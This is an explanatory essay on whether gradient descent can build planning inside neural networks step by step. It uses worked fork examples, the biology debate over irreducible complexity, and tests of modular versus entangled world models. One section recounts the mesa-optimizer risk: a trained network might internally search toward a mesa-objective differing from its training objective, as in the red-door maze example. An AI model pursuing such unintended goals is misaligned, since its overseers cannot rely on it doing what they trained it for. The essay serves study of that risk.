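# Modular and entangled planning in neural networks, and the argument that planning must arrive all at once

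## Planning inside a trained network: the three functions and how training works

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the position on a game board, combines it with the weights through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces an output, such as a move. The intermediate results are called activations. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, so researchers who want to know how the finished network chooses its moves have to examine its weights and activations.

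Some networks seem to choose their moves by planning, which means predicting and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions and choosing an action on that basis. This planning happens within the network's own computation, without a search routine added by a programmer. One argument holds that training could not build this ability gradually, because planning requires predicting, evaluating and choosing, and each function is useless without the other two. Whether the argument works depends largely on whether separate parts of the network perform these functions or one entangled set of weights performs all three.

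### Loss and gradient descent

Training requires a number, called the loss, that measures how badly the network is doing. For a network that labels photographs, the loss measures how far its labels are from the correct ones. Networks that act, for example in a game or a maze, usually learn by reinforcement learning. Some of their actions bring rewards, and the loss falls as the network collects more rewards.

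Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps. For every weight, it computes how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved by a tiny amount. It then shifts all the weights together, each in proportion to its own effect, and repeats the calculation from the new position, a great many times over. Because each step follows the slope at the current position, gradient descent cannot accept a change that is useless now on the strength of what the change will make possible later. A weight whose small movements leave the loss where it was gets no push at all. (Real training is a little less strict than this, since it estimates the slope from a sample of examples, and some of its steps therefore go the wrong way.)

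The loss is calculated from the network's outputs. Unless there is also a penalty on the weights, two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

### A fork with two paths

Suppose a network controls a traveller at a fork. The left path gives a reward of 1 on its second step, the right path gives a reward of 2 on its third step, and neither gives any other reward. Later rewards count for less, as they usually do in reinforcement learning, so a reward at step k is multiplied by 0.9 to the power k − 1. Going left is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and going right is worth 0.9² × 2 = 1.62. A value function estimates the total future reward, discounted in this way, from a situation or from an action in a situation.

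A network can learn to go right without any planning. For example, a network with a single weight w might go right with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Its expected reward is 0.9(1 − p) + 1.62p, or 0.9 + 0.72p, and its loss is the negative of the expected reward. At w = 0 the network goes right half the time, and its expected reward is 1.26. The slope of the loss there is −0.18, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves w to 0.18, which raises p to about 0.545 and the expected reward to about 1.29. After enough steps the network nearly always goes right, although it has no information about where either path leads.

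The network has learned a heuristic, a rule that maps features of a situation to an action or a score without considering alternatives. A network could also store scores learned from past trips, 0.9 for "fork, left" and 1.62 for "fork, right", and choose the action with the higher score. Those stored scores are heuristics too, because the network gets each one directly from the features of the situation, without predicting anything.

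A heuristic and a plan can lead to different choices when the layout changes. Suppose the network can see the whole map, and the right-hand reward is moved further away. If the reward is on the eighth step, it is worth 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, and going right is still better. If it is on the ninth step, it is worth about 0.86, and going left is better. The one-weight network goes right in both cases, while a planner calculates the new totals and goes left in the second case without further training.

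But heuristics can be much better than "go right". With a discount of 0.9, the rule "take the reward of 2 unless it comes seven or more steps later than the reward of 1" gives the correct answer at every fork between one reward of 1 and one reward of 2. An observer who saw only the traveller's choices at such forks could not tell the rule from planning. The rule fails when a wall blocks a path or a second reward lies behind the first. Good behaviour on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence of planning, which is why so much of the research on this subject looks inside networks.

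### The three functions

A planner at the fork has to do three things. First, it has to predict what follows from each action, and whatever in the network does this is its *world model*. Here, left leads to an empty step and then a reward of 1, and right leads to two empty steps and then a reward of 2. Second, it has to score how good each predicted future is, here 0.9 for left and 1.62 for right, and whatever does this is its *evaluator*. Third, it has to use these scores to choose one action, which is *selection*. Nothing reaches the output, where the loss is measured, until after selection.

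*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of a network trained on a box-pushing puzzle, defines search in nearly the same way. Under its definition, a search algorithm generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. Generating the plans is easy at the fork, where there are only two, but takes much more work in chess. The definition also allows a network to evaluate its plans with heuristics or a partial model of the world. A chess program that looks five moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by a learned rule of thumb is therefore still planning, because it applies the rule to predicted positions and uses the scores to choose its move.

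### Functions and components

Prediction, evaluation and selection are *functions*, meaning things the network does. A *component* is an identifiable part of the network, such as a particular group of weights. A network can predict without having a separate component that does the predicting.

Engineers made this distinction long before anyone looked for planning in neural networks. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, defines a product's function as what it does, and a component as a separable part or, more loosely, any distinct region of the product, which includes software subroutines. He compares two cargo trailers. In the first, a separate part does each job. A box protects the cargo from the weather, a hitch connects the trailer to the vehicle, and springs suspend the structure. The second trailer does the same jobs without separate springs.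 Its body has an upper and a lower half with slots cut into them, and the strip of material between two slots acts as a spring, so the body both protects the cargo and provides the suspension. Someone looking for a detachable suspension part in this trailer would not find one, but would be wrong to conclude that the trailer had no suspension.

A similar network can be built for the fork. Each square on the map has one number. A square with a reward starts with the size of that reward, and every other square repeatedly updates its number to 0.9 times the largest number among the squares it leads to. On the right path, the 2 becomes 1.8 one square back and 1.62 on the first square of the path. On the left path, the 1 becomes 0.9. The traveller steps towards the larger number and so goes right. This network predicts, because the numbers travel along the routes that actions would take, and it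 evaluates, because the numbers are correctly discounted for delay. But the connection between two neighbouring squares, with its weight of 0.9, both records that one square leads to the other and applies the discount, so cutting it removes part of the world model and part of the evaluator together.

At the other extreme, designers can give each function its own part of the network. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that looks ahead through a tree of possible action sequences. An encoder turns the current observation into a list of numbers representing the situation. A transition function predicts the next such list for each action, and the network applies it repeatedly to build the tree to a fixed depth. A reward function predicts the immediate reward of each action, a value function scores the predicted situations, and a backup function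 carries the scores up the branches to the actions available now. The transition function is the intended world model, the reward and value functions form the evaluator, and the backup and the final choice of the best-scoring action handle selection. On the fork, a tree of depth three with perfect predictions and a backup that always keeps the best branch would compute 0 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.62 for the right path, the same total as before.

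Even in this design, a part may not do what its name suggests. Farquhar and colleagues trained all the parts jointly, on the accuracy of the final action scores, so the transition function could produce any list of numbers that led to good scores, whether or not the list described the situation that would follow. They acknowledge that their transition model is "only weakly grounded in the actual environment", and that one can just as well regard the network as model-free, meaning that it has no explicit world model. They also tried adding a loss that pulled the predicted situations towards the ones that actually followed. This did not improve performance, but a similar loss on the predicted rewards did.

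Researchers disagree about whether planning requires a particular component, such as a world model, or only a function. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) defines planning as interacting with a simulator or a world model to inform the choice of later actions. Explicit planning agents do this. MuZero, for example, runs a tree search over a model it has learned. Implicit planning agents have neither a learned world model nor an explicit planning algorithm, and are described as merely exhibiting "planning-like behavior". *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that one such agent does plan, and it drops the requirement of an explicit world model. Under its definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences by any method, and acts under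 their influence. This definition is better for the present question, because requiring a separate world model would rule out planning without one by definition.

### Mesa-optimizers, and where the question comes from

The worry that training could produce planning nobody asked for took its present form in an AI safety paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone does not make a system an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but the search for a design that would do this was carried out by the human who designed it, not by the cap. Hubinger called the definition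 "very mechanistic" in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021).

Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective by which it searches is its *mesa-objective*. The two objectives can differ, because training depends only on how well the outputs do on the training examples. In their example, every door in a training maze is red, and the reward is for reaching a door. A network that searches for routes to red things scores perfectly in training. If the doors are then blue and other objects are red, it may navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

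Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as a concrete example of a network that optimizes. Farquhar and colleagues, who designed this tree-building network, deliberately built the search into it. But Hubinger and colleagues add that one could imagine an ordinary network that outputs action scores learning a similar algorithm by itself, if it were flexible enough to represent one. This establishes that some setting of the weights could produce such a network, but leaves open how training would reach that setting.

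The definition is weak where a function doesn't correspond to a separate component. Hubinger and colleagues insist that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself running a search, not a subsystem or little agent inside it. But they also require the objective to be explicitly represented, which suggests that one could point to it. It is unclear how explicit the representation must be. In the map of numbers above, the objective is partly in the starting numbers and partly in every connection. They concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that it would be hard to establish whether a given network is one.

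They do have an account of when training should favour search over heuristics. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because simple rules play it perfectly. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that. The paper puts the contrast into a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still in play. Let training have P bits to spend on an environment made up of N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x), and training spreads what remains over all the situations. Each situation then receives

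(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, because the network can spend its own x afresh on whichever situation it faces. With invented figures of P = 1,000 and a cost of 200 bits for a network that searches 5 bits' worth, ten situations get 100 bits each from heuristics alone and only 85 with search. With a hundred situations the comparison reverses, 10 bits against 13. Search pays in varied environments, and the paper adds a separate argument that it is also a compact way to encode a complicated policy.

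The model accounts for the resources that search requires, but not for whether training can build search gradually, which is the only way gradient descent can build it. Training may never reach a search algorithm that brings no benefit until most of it is in place, even where that algorithm would perform best. But if a crude, partial search already lowers the loss a little, ordinary training could lead step by step to networks that plan towards objectives nobody chose for them.

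## The irreducibility argument, premise by premise

According to the irreducibility argument, no such step-by-step route to planning exists. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Planning requires prediction, evaluation and selection.
2. Each of these functions has its own component in the network.
3. No component lowers the loss without the other two.
4. Gradient descent builds only what lowers the loss now.
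5. Therefore, gradient descent cannot build planning one component at a time.

This version is a reconstruction. Nobody appears to have published the full argument, although parts of it come up in online discussions of AI safety.

All three components could still appear together by luck, for instance if the network's random initial weights happened to contain rough versions of them. The argument therefore shows that training will never produce a planner only if such luck is too rare to matter. If the luck is common enough, planning should appear suddenly instead of developing gradually.

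### Three functions and three components

The first premise is true by definition, since planning requires predicting, evaluating and choosing. But it is about functions, while the second premise is about components. In the map of numbers described earlier, each connection contributes to both prediction and evaluation, so the second premise is false of that network even though the first is true.

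The third premise is very plausible if the components are separate. Suppose the traveller's network consists only of a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism, each either present or absent. Without an evaluator, the network predicts that the right path leads to a reward of 2 after two empty steps, but nothing turns this prediction into a preference. Without a world model, the evaluator has no predicted future to score. Without a selection mechanism, the scores of 0.9 and 1.62 never affect the output. In seven of the eight possible combinations, at least one component is missing, so the traveller picks a path at random and has an expected reward of 1.26. Only the complete set raises this to 1.62. A network with two of the components does no better than a network with none, so gradient descent on the loss does not favour building the first component or the second.

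This calculation relies on the second premise because it treats each component as able to exist without the others. Prediction and evaluation are not separable in this way in the map of numbers. If the weight of 0.9 on its connections were zero, no square would carry any information about rewards further on. As the weight rises from zero, prediction and evaluation grow together, so the network never has one complete and the other missing.

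Even so, a small increase in the weight may not help. If the weight is c, the number on the first square is c for the left path and 2c² for the right. At c = 0.3 these are 0.3 and 0.18, so the traveller goes left and gets 0.9, which is worse than choosing at random. The right path gets the higher number only when c is above 0.5. But at a fork where both rewards are on the second step, the numbers are c and 2c, and any positive weight leads to the correct choice. Whether a weak version of this planner beats random choice therefore depends on which forks appear in training. Blending the functions removes the main reason to believe that unfinished planners are useless, but some may still be useless or worse.

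### What gradient descent can build

The fourth premise is roughly right as a description of gradient descent, although its exact mathematical form matters a great deal. Thane Ruthenis came close to it in a discussion collected in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum. The discussion was about agents in environments so varied that they could not store all the heuristics they needed and would have to work out new ones as they went along. Ruthenis could not see how the machinery for doing this would appear unless the training algorithm built it, and he thought the algorithm would do so only if the machinery helped to achieve the reward. But he was asking about the machinery as a whole, and the irreducibility argument needs the stricter claim that every stage of building the machinery must help.

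The closest thing to a published debate about that stricter claim is in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that reinforcement learning need not produce networks that seek reward, because a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and this can happen without the network representing reward as a goal.

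Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a network with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually do better by choosing the actions it expected to be rewarded, so he expected gradient descent to favour that policy over time. He took Turner to be claiming that gradient descent is too greedy and local to find such a policy if the network is not already thinking about reward. Christiano asked why the same reasoning did not make GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict text, surprising. He took GPT-3 to represent the meanings of words as well as statistical associations between them, and asked how gradient descent had produced representations of meaning if the network had none at the start.

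Turner answered that he had covered part of this in a footnote, which said that training does more than rearrange existing thoughts, since it can turn random weights into a working image classifier. But its refinements are "local in parameter-space" and depend on the weights already in use. He admitted that someone who read only the essay might wonder why he believed gradient descent could train anything at all. He explained his view with the example of an agent in a maze. When the agent gets a reward after moving right, the update strengthens computations that move it right when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there. Those computations have to distinguish exits from walls, so Turner expected the agent to develop features that represent the layout of the maze. He did not think the same reasoning applied to features that represent the reward signal itself. He considered GPT-3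 a somewhat different case, because training on text gives exact gradients towards the desired output and reinforcement learning does not.

Neither of them was discussing whether planning has three components, but Christiano's question is a problem for any version of the fourth premise on which gradient descent can only strengthen abilities a network already has, since a network with random weights has hardly any. A defender of the irreducibility argument therefore has to explain why planning is harder to learn than word meaning. The obvious explanation, that a network can represent meaning a little better at each step whereas a third of a planner is useless, repeats the third premise, which was plausible only because the components were assumed to be separate.

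Turner's maze poses a different problem. An agent that can tell walls from exits has part of what it needs to predict where its moves will lead. It learned to tell them apart because doing so helped it choose its next move. So part of a world model can lower the loss before the network does any planning.

The two also disagreed about what counts as an explanation. Christiano held that if one network has a lower loss than another, that is a strong but not conclusive reason to think gradient descent will find the one with the lower loss. Turner replied that this was a reason to expect the result but didn't describe the causal steps that would produce it. The irreducibility argument is about those steps, so showing that a planner would have a low loss doesn't refute it.

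### Irreducible complexity in biology

Biologists have argued for decades about a claim with the same form. In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), the biochemist Michael Behe called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and effectively stops working when any one is removed. In *Reply to my critics* (2001), he roughly restated this as "if one removes a component from a system, function is lost". His examples included blood clotting and the bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail with which some bacteria swim. He argued that natural selection could not produce such a system directly, by gradually improving a simpler version that worked the same way, because a version missing any part would not work. *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code*, a paper on how cells came to make proteins, summarizes such criticisms as saying that intermediate stages "would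 have no selective value", so evolution could not preserve them. Behe took this as evidence of intelligent design, a conclusion the scientific community has rejected.

The irreducibility argument closely matches the argument about planning, with biological parts in place of the network's components and reproductive success in place of a lower loss. Behe considered what happens when a part is removed from a finished system, and inferred from that how the system must have arisen.

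The geneticist Hermann Muller explained why this inference fails long before Behe made it. He wrote in a 1918 paper that many characteristics that were "originally merely an asset finally became necessary" because other characteristics had changed in ways that depended on them. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers objections to evolution, quotes the paper at length and illustrates the idea with a bridge. Three stones in a row make a crude bridge. Someone lays a long flat stone across the top, then removes the middle stone. The bridge worked at every stage, but it now collapses if it loses any of its three remaining stones. The American science-education group NCSE also argues that a system that collapses without one of its parts may still have arisen gradually.

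A planner could in principle develop like the bridge. Suppose a network plays a game tolerably well by heuristics, and a crude form of lookahead then improves its moves in a few positions. With further training, the network comes to rely on the lookahead and loses the old heuristics it no longer needs. Disabling the lookahead would then leave the network barely able to play. This would show how much the finished network depends on lookahead, even though the lookahead began as an optional addition.

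Richard Thornhill and David Ussery sorted such histories into four kinds in *A Classification of Possible Routes of Darwinian Evolution* (2000). Change along a single line, such as the lengthening of the giraffe's neck, cannot produce an irreducibly complex structure, but changes in several parts at about the same time can. For example, a fully formed retina and a pinhole eye each need the other, but they can develop together in small steps, the retina from a single light-sensitive cell and the eye from a shallow hollow. Thornhill and Ussery conceded part of Behe's case, because they thought this route could not produce an irreducibly complex structure whose parts are "functionally indivisible", meaning that at least one alteration to such a part would stop the whole structure from working.

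Their other two routes are indirect and can produce even those structures. In one, a structure loses a redundant part, as with the middle stone of the bridge. Reptiles and mammals have jaw joints made from different pairs of bones, and fossils of intermediate animals have both joints, so the jaw could keep working while the older joint disappeared. In the other, a part that evolved for one purpose comes to serve another. Feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

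Biologists disagree about how often adoption happens. *Intelligent Design versus Evolution* quotes H. Allen Orr, an evolutionary biologist and critic of Behe, who thought it unlikely that parts would evolve elsewhere and then move wholesale into a new system. He compared this to hoping that half a car's transmission would help operate the airbags. Orr preferred Muller's explanation, in which a part first improves a system and only later becomes essential to it. Thornhill and Ussery considered adoption widespread among molecules. They gave the example of eye lens proteins that are closely related or identical to proteins that protect other tissues from stress.

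### An experiment with digital organisms

A computer can record every stage in the history of a complex structure, which fossils rarely do. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for the computing time they need to run. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. A program gains extra computing time by performing any of nine logic functions on the numbers it reads in. The most complex, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing one of the two simplest functions doubled the rate at which a program gained computing time, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

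Every population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but perform none of the nine functions. The populations then evolved for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations of that ancestor. Lenski and colleagues varied which of the eight simpler functions earned a reward, with these results:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
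| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, one for every way of leaving out one or two simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each of them, so no single stepping stone was essential, and the difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance. But EQU never evolved when no simpler function was rewarded, even though those populations tried more programs. They averaged about 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations where every function was rewarded.

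Lenski and colleagues then tested each of the 60 instructions in the first program to perform EQU in one of the successful populations. They replaced each instruction in turn with a blank one, and in 35 cases the program could no longer perform EQU. By Behe's definition, these 35 instructions form an irreducibly complex system. Yet the program's parent, which could not perform EQU, differed from it by a single mutation. Eight of the 35 instructions came from the original ancestor. The other 27 evolved later, 26 of them before any program in the line of descent performed EQU. Twenty-two of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions.

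So parts that are all indispensable now need not have arrived together. Likewise, if disabling any one of several components destroys a trained network's ability to plan, those components depend on one another in the finished network, but they may have developed at very different times. Removing parts one at a time can also make a system look simpler than it is. One evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program the researchers could write by hand. But it contained some redundancy, so removing single instructions did not reveal every instruction involved.

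*Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004), a post on the blog The Panda's Thumb, presents the experiment as a problem for proponents of intelligent design. The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a system with many indispensable parts cannot evolve by small steps. But the result for populations rewarded only for EQU supports a more modest version of the irreducibility argument. If nothing short of the complete system brings any benefit, a process that keeps only immediate improvements may never find it. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, because it holds that complex features arise from simpler ones that were already useful. For planning, the question is whether ordinary training tasks also contain useful intermediate stages, which this experiment cannot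 answer because the researchers chose its rewards.

### How gradient descent differs from evolution

Evolution tries random changes, and the changed organisms then compete. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights at once, so it can improve several parts together by small amounts, as the parts of the eye improve in Thornhill and Ussery's account. A weight can also become slightly larger, whereas an instruction in a digital organism is either present or absent. Both differences make the irreducibility argument less convincing for networks than for organisms, as long as the first small improvements lower the loss.

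Other differences favour the argument. The program that Lenski and colleagues analysed was 111 mutational steps away from its ancestor: 45 were beneficial, 48 made no difference to reproductive success and 18 were harmful. The harmful steps included the one just before EQU appeared, which destroyed a simple function called NAND and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Reversing that mutation in the program that had acquired EQU removed EQU too. Three of the 23 successful populations reached EQU in this way, through a harmful mutation on which it depended. Gradient descent has no population in which a worse network can survive until a lucky change improves it, and, noise aside, it would never take a small step that made the network much worse.

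Behe's second definition, from 2000, fits this situation better than his original one. Under it, as quoted in doc.surf's *irreducible complexity*, an evolutionary pathway is irreducibly complex if it includes one or more necessary mutations that selection did not favour, and its degree of irreducible complexity is the number of such mutations. The pathway through the loss of NAND meets this definition, and evolution completed it anyway. For a network, the corresponding obstacle would be a stretch of training that it has to cross to become a planner but on which no small change lowers the loss. Such a stretch is a better target for the irreducibility argument than the finished planner, because it concerns how the planner developed.

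Lenski and colleagues also rewarded each simpler function separately, whereas a network that plays a game usually gets no separate reward for predicting what will happen next. Better predictions lower its loss only if they improve its moves. But a language model's loss directly measures how well it predicts text, so better predictions lower the loss immediately, whether or not the model uses them to plan.

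### Ways to deny the conclusion

The conclusion can be false even if a planner has three separate components. A component may first have been useful for another purpose. For example, Turner's maze agent could learn to recognise walls to choose its next move, and only later use the same features to predict the results of several moves. A component may also begin as a small improvement to a working network and become essential after the rest of the network has adapted to it. In both cases the third premise is false, because the component lowered the loss before the planner was complete.

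The other way is to reject the second premise and hold that the same weights perform more than one of the functions. Darwin used a similar idea in a passage of the *Origin of Species* that the University of Utah's *Darwin's critique of the argument from irreducible complexity* reproduces. He warned against concluding that an organ could not have formed gradually, partly because one organ can perform "wholly distinct functions" at the same time. A dragonfly larva, for example, uses its gut both to digest food and to breathe. In the program that performed EQU, most of the instructions necessary for EQU also served simpler functions, but each was still indispensable.

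Blending challenges the assumption of three separate parts, on which the rest of the argument depends. If a network's prediction and evaluation have always used the same weights, it makes no sense to ask which one training built first. One can still ask whether the first weak version of the blended computation lowered the loss. At the fork, it did not when the connection weight was below 0.5.

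## What modular and entangled mean, and how to tell them apart

Functions can share parts of a network to varying degrees, so the second premise of the irreducibility argument may be nearly true of one network and badly wrong about another. We need a definition of separateness, and ways to measure it, to find out how well the premise holds for a given network.

### Near-decomposability

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave the classic account of systems whose parts are separate only to a degree. The blog post *Complex systems* (2011) restates his distinction, calling a system decomposable if its behaviour is the sum of the independent behaviours of its parts, and nearly decomposable if the parts affect one another only slightly compared with the workings of the whole.

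*The Architecture of Complexity* uses the example of heat flowing through an insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every hour the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves, while the difference between two rooms shrinks by 1%. After ten hours, the cubicles have lost 99.9% of their difference, but the rooms still have about 90% of theirs. In the short run, each room is almost unaffected by the others. In the long run, the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature, so it doesn't matter which of their cubicles was warm.

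A single decision by a neural network is like the short run, and training is like the long run. Two parts of the network may hardly affect each other during a decision and still adapt to each other over training, because the same loss drives changes in both.

A network implements two functions *modularly* if it can be divided into parts so that disabling one part destroys one function and leaves the other almost intact, and disabling another part does the reverse. The functions are *entangled* to the extent that no division achieves this. For example, a network is highly modular if disabling one group of weights makes 90% of its predictions wrong but only 4% of its scores, and disabling another group has the opposite effect. It is highly entangled if every group of weights that ruins the predictions when disabled also makes 70% of the scores wrong.

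Modularity is easier to establish than entanglement. One successful division of the network proves that an implementation is modular, but a failed attempt may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong division. The weights in a part need not be adjacent, so there are a huge number of possible divisions.

*Simon on complexity* (2013), another blog post, objects that causes in a non-linear system may be impossible to disentangle, because small differences can have large effects. Neural networks are non-linear, and many of their units output zero until their input passes a threshold. A connection between two parts may therefore have no effect on any input a researcher tries but a large effect on some other input, so a measurement of modularity is reliable only for inputs like those tested.

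A parable in Simon's paper bears on the irreducibility argument. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 pieces, and whatever they are working on falls apart when the telephone interrupts them. One builds each watch in a single run, while the other builds stable groups of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1% at each piece, the first watchmaker places an average of about 2.3 million pieces to finish a watch, and the second only about 1,200. Modules therefore make gradual construction much easier, provided that each one holds together before the watch is complete. According to the irreducibility argument, the components of a planner lack this property, so the difficulty it describes does not come from modularity alone.

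### Shared weights, shared activations and shared quantities

Two functions share *weights* if both computations use the same weights. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes how conditional prediction can let a single model both model the world and choose actions. For instance, a network that has learned to fill gaps in records of past trips could predict the next square when given an action, and supply an action when given the next square. The same weights produce both answers, but the network outputs them separately, so a researcher can overwrite one without changing the other.

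Two functions share *activations* if the same units carry the results of both. Suppose a network predicts that the right-hand reward is x = 3 steps away and gives that path a score of y = 1.62. One unit holds x + y = 4.62 and another holds x − y = 1.38. Disabling either unit damages both the prediction and the score. But half the sum of the two units is x, and half their difference is y. A researcher can therefore raise the score without changing the prediction by adding a small amount to the first unit and subtracting the same amount from the second. Whether this network looks entangled or modular depends on whether the researcher disables single units or works with combinations of them.

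In other networks, a single *quantity* serves as both prediction and score. In the map of numbers from the first section, the 1.62 on the first square of the right path summarises both what lies ahead and how good it is. A reward of 2 on the third step would give the same number as a reward of 1.8 on the second or 1.62 on the first. No combination of units will separate the prediction from the score on that square, because the network never computed them separately.

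These distinctions matter because gradient descent changes weights. Functions that share only activations may depend on different weights, so training could build one long before the other. If two functions share weights, a change that improves one may improve the other, damage it or have no effect on it. If one number performs both functions, they must appear at the same time.

### Tests of separateness

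To test for modularity, a researcher can disable different parts of the network and measure both prediction and evaluation each time. If disabling some weights harms prediction more than evaluation, that is only weak evidence of modularity, because prediction may just be more fragile. The researcher also needs to find weights that, when disabled, harm evaluation more than prediction.

Disabling the world model ruins the evaluator's scores even in a perfectly modular planner, because the evaluator then receives bad predictions. To correct for this, the researcher can copy the predictions from an undamaged run into the damaged network. If the scores return to 0.9 and 1.62, the evaluator was intact and only lacked correct predictions. If they are still wrong, the evaluator was using some of the disabled weights.

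Another test replaces the objective and keeps everything else the same. The researcher changes the size of a reward, signals the change through the network's inputs or edits the number that represents the reward, and checks the network's next choice before any further training. If the choice is right for the new reward, the network's predictions did not depend on the old one. If the network chooses as it did before, it may have no predictions, or its predictions may be useful only for the old objective. Some alignment researchers hope to use this kind of edit to give a planner a safer objective.

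The reverse test keeps the objective and changes the dynamics, meaning what each action leads to, for example by putting a wall across the right-hand path. If the network turns left as soon as it receives this information, it has an evaluator that can score new predictions. If it needs many failed trips first, it had probably stored the consequences of going right in a form that it could not update piece by piece.

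Finally, a researcher can try to read one function out of the activations without the other. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model that learns to estimate some quantity, such as the distance to a reward, from a network's activations.

### Why a successful probe does not show a separate part

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the quantity. In the example with x + y and x − y, a very simple probe recovers the predicted distance exactly, although no unit is devoted to it.

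The probe may also calculate something that the network doesn't represent separately. Suppose every right-hand path in a set of test mazes ends in a reward of 2. The map of numbers puts 2 × 0.9ᵏ on a square that is k steps before the reward, so a probe can calculate k from that number. From 1.62, for example, it gets the correct distance, k = 2. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network keeps a prediction of distance apart from its score, when it has only the score. A test of whether two functions are separate needs examples in which they vary independently, such as mazes where the size of the reward doesn't depend on its distance. A score of 1.62 would then correspond to several distances, so the probe couldn't calculate the distance from the score alone.

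*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods of this kind can leave it unclear whether a world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two jointly. Researchers often also change the activations that the probe reads, to see whether the agent then acts as if the world had changed. If it does, the agent uses the information, but this does not show that the agent has a separate part for it, since editing the 1.62 in the map of numbers would also change the traveller's choice.

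### The successor representation

Peter Dayan's *successor representation*, from 1993, passes one of these tests and fails another. It stores, for each action, how often the agent will visit each place in future, with later visits counting for less. At the fork, going left reaches the left goal on the second step, which counts as 0.9 of a visit. Going right reaches the right goal on the third step, which counts as 0.9² = 0.81. To score an action, the network multiplies these numbers by the rewards and adds up the results:

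- left: 0.9 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0.9
- right: 0 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.62

The stored numbers come from experience. For each goal, the goal square has the number 1, and every time the traveller moves from one square to the next, the number for the old square shifts towards 0.9 times the number for the new one. This resembles the map of numbers, except that each square has a separate number for every goal and the rewards are used only at the end.

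If the left reward becomes 3 and the network receives the new figure, the scores are 2.7 for left and 1.62 for right, and the traveller switches to the left path immediately. But if a wall blocks the right path, the stored 0.81 is wrong. The right path still scores 1.62, so the traveller keeps going right and running into the wall until experience has lowered the stored number enough.

Here is how four networks respond to the two changes, assuming that each receives the new information in a form it can use:

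| Network | The left reward becomes 3 | A wall blocks the right path |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action scores | Wrong until it relearns | Wrong until it relearns |
| Successor representation | Right immediately | Wrong until it relearns |
| Map of numbers | Right immediately | Right immediately |
| Tree with separate, accurate parts | Right immediately | Right immediately |

So separability varies in kind as well as degree. The successor representation stores rewards separately from predictions, but it combines the layout, the discount and the traveller's habits in each stored number. Those habits can cause errors even when only the rewards change. Suppose the right path has a side branch that the traveller never takes. The stored number of visits to that branch is 0, so a new reward of 10 there adds nothing to the score for going right.

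In the table, the map of numbers does as well as the tree, because its rewards are in the starting numbers and a researcher can represent a wall by cutting one connection. Changing the discount tells them apart. At a discount of 0.4, left is worth 0.4 and right is worth 0.4² × 2 = 0.32, so the traveller should go left. In the tree, the researcher can change the discount in one place, the step that carries scores back up the branches. In the map, the researcher has to change every connection, and the connections also record which squares lead where. So good behaviour after one kind of change is not enough to show that a network is modular.

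### World models that are accurate only about value

A world model may occupy its own part of the network and still depend on the objective. Suppose a network predicts that the right path has one empty step followed by a reward of 1.8, when it actually has two empty steps followed by a reward of 2. The error doesn't change the score, since 0.9 × 1.8 and 0.9² × 2 are both 1.62.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues defined this idea exactly in 2020 and called it *value equivalence*. The definition uses a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and a set of value functions. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy and value function in these sets, looking one step ahead in either gives the same sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next situation. With only a few policies and value functions, very different models can qualify. Fewer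 qualify as the sets grow, and if the sets include every policy and value function, only a model with the true dynamics qualifies.

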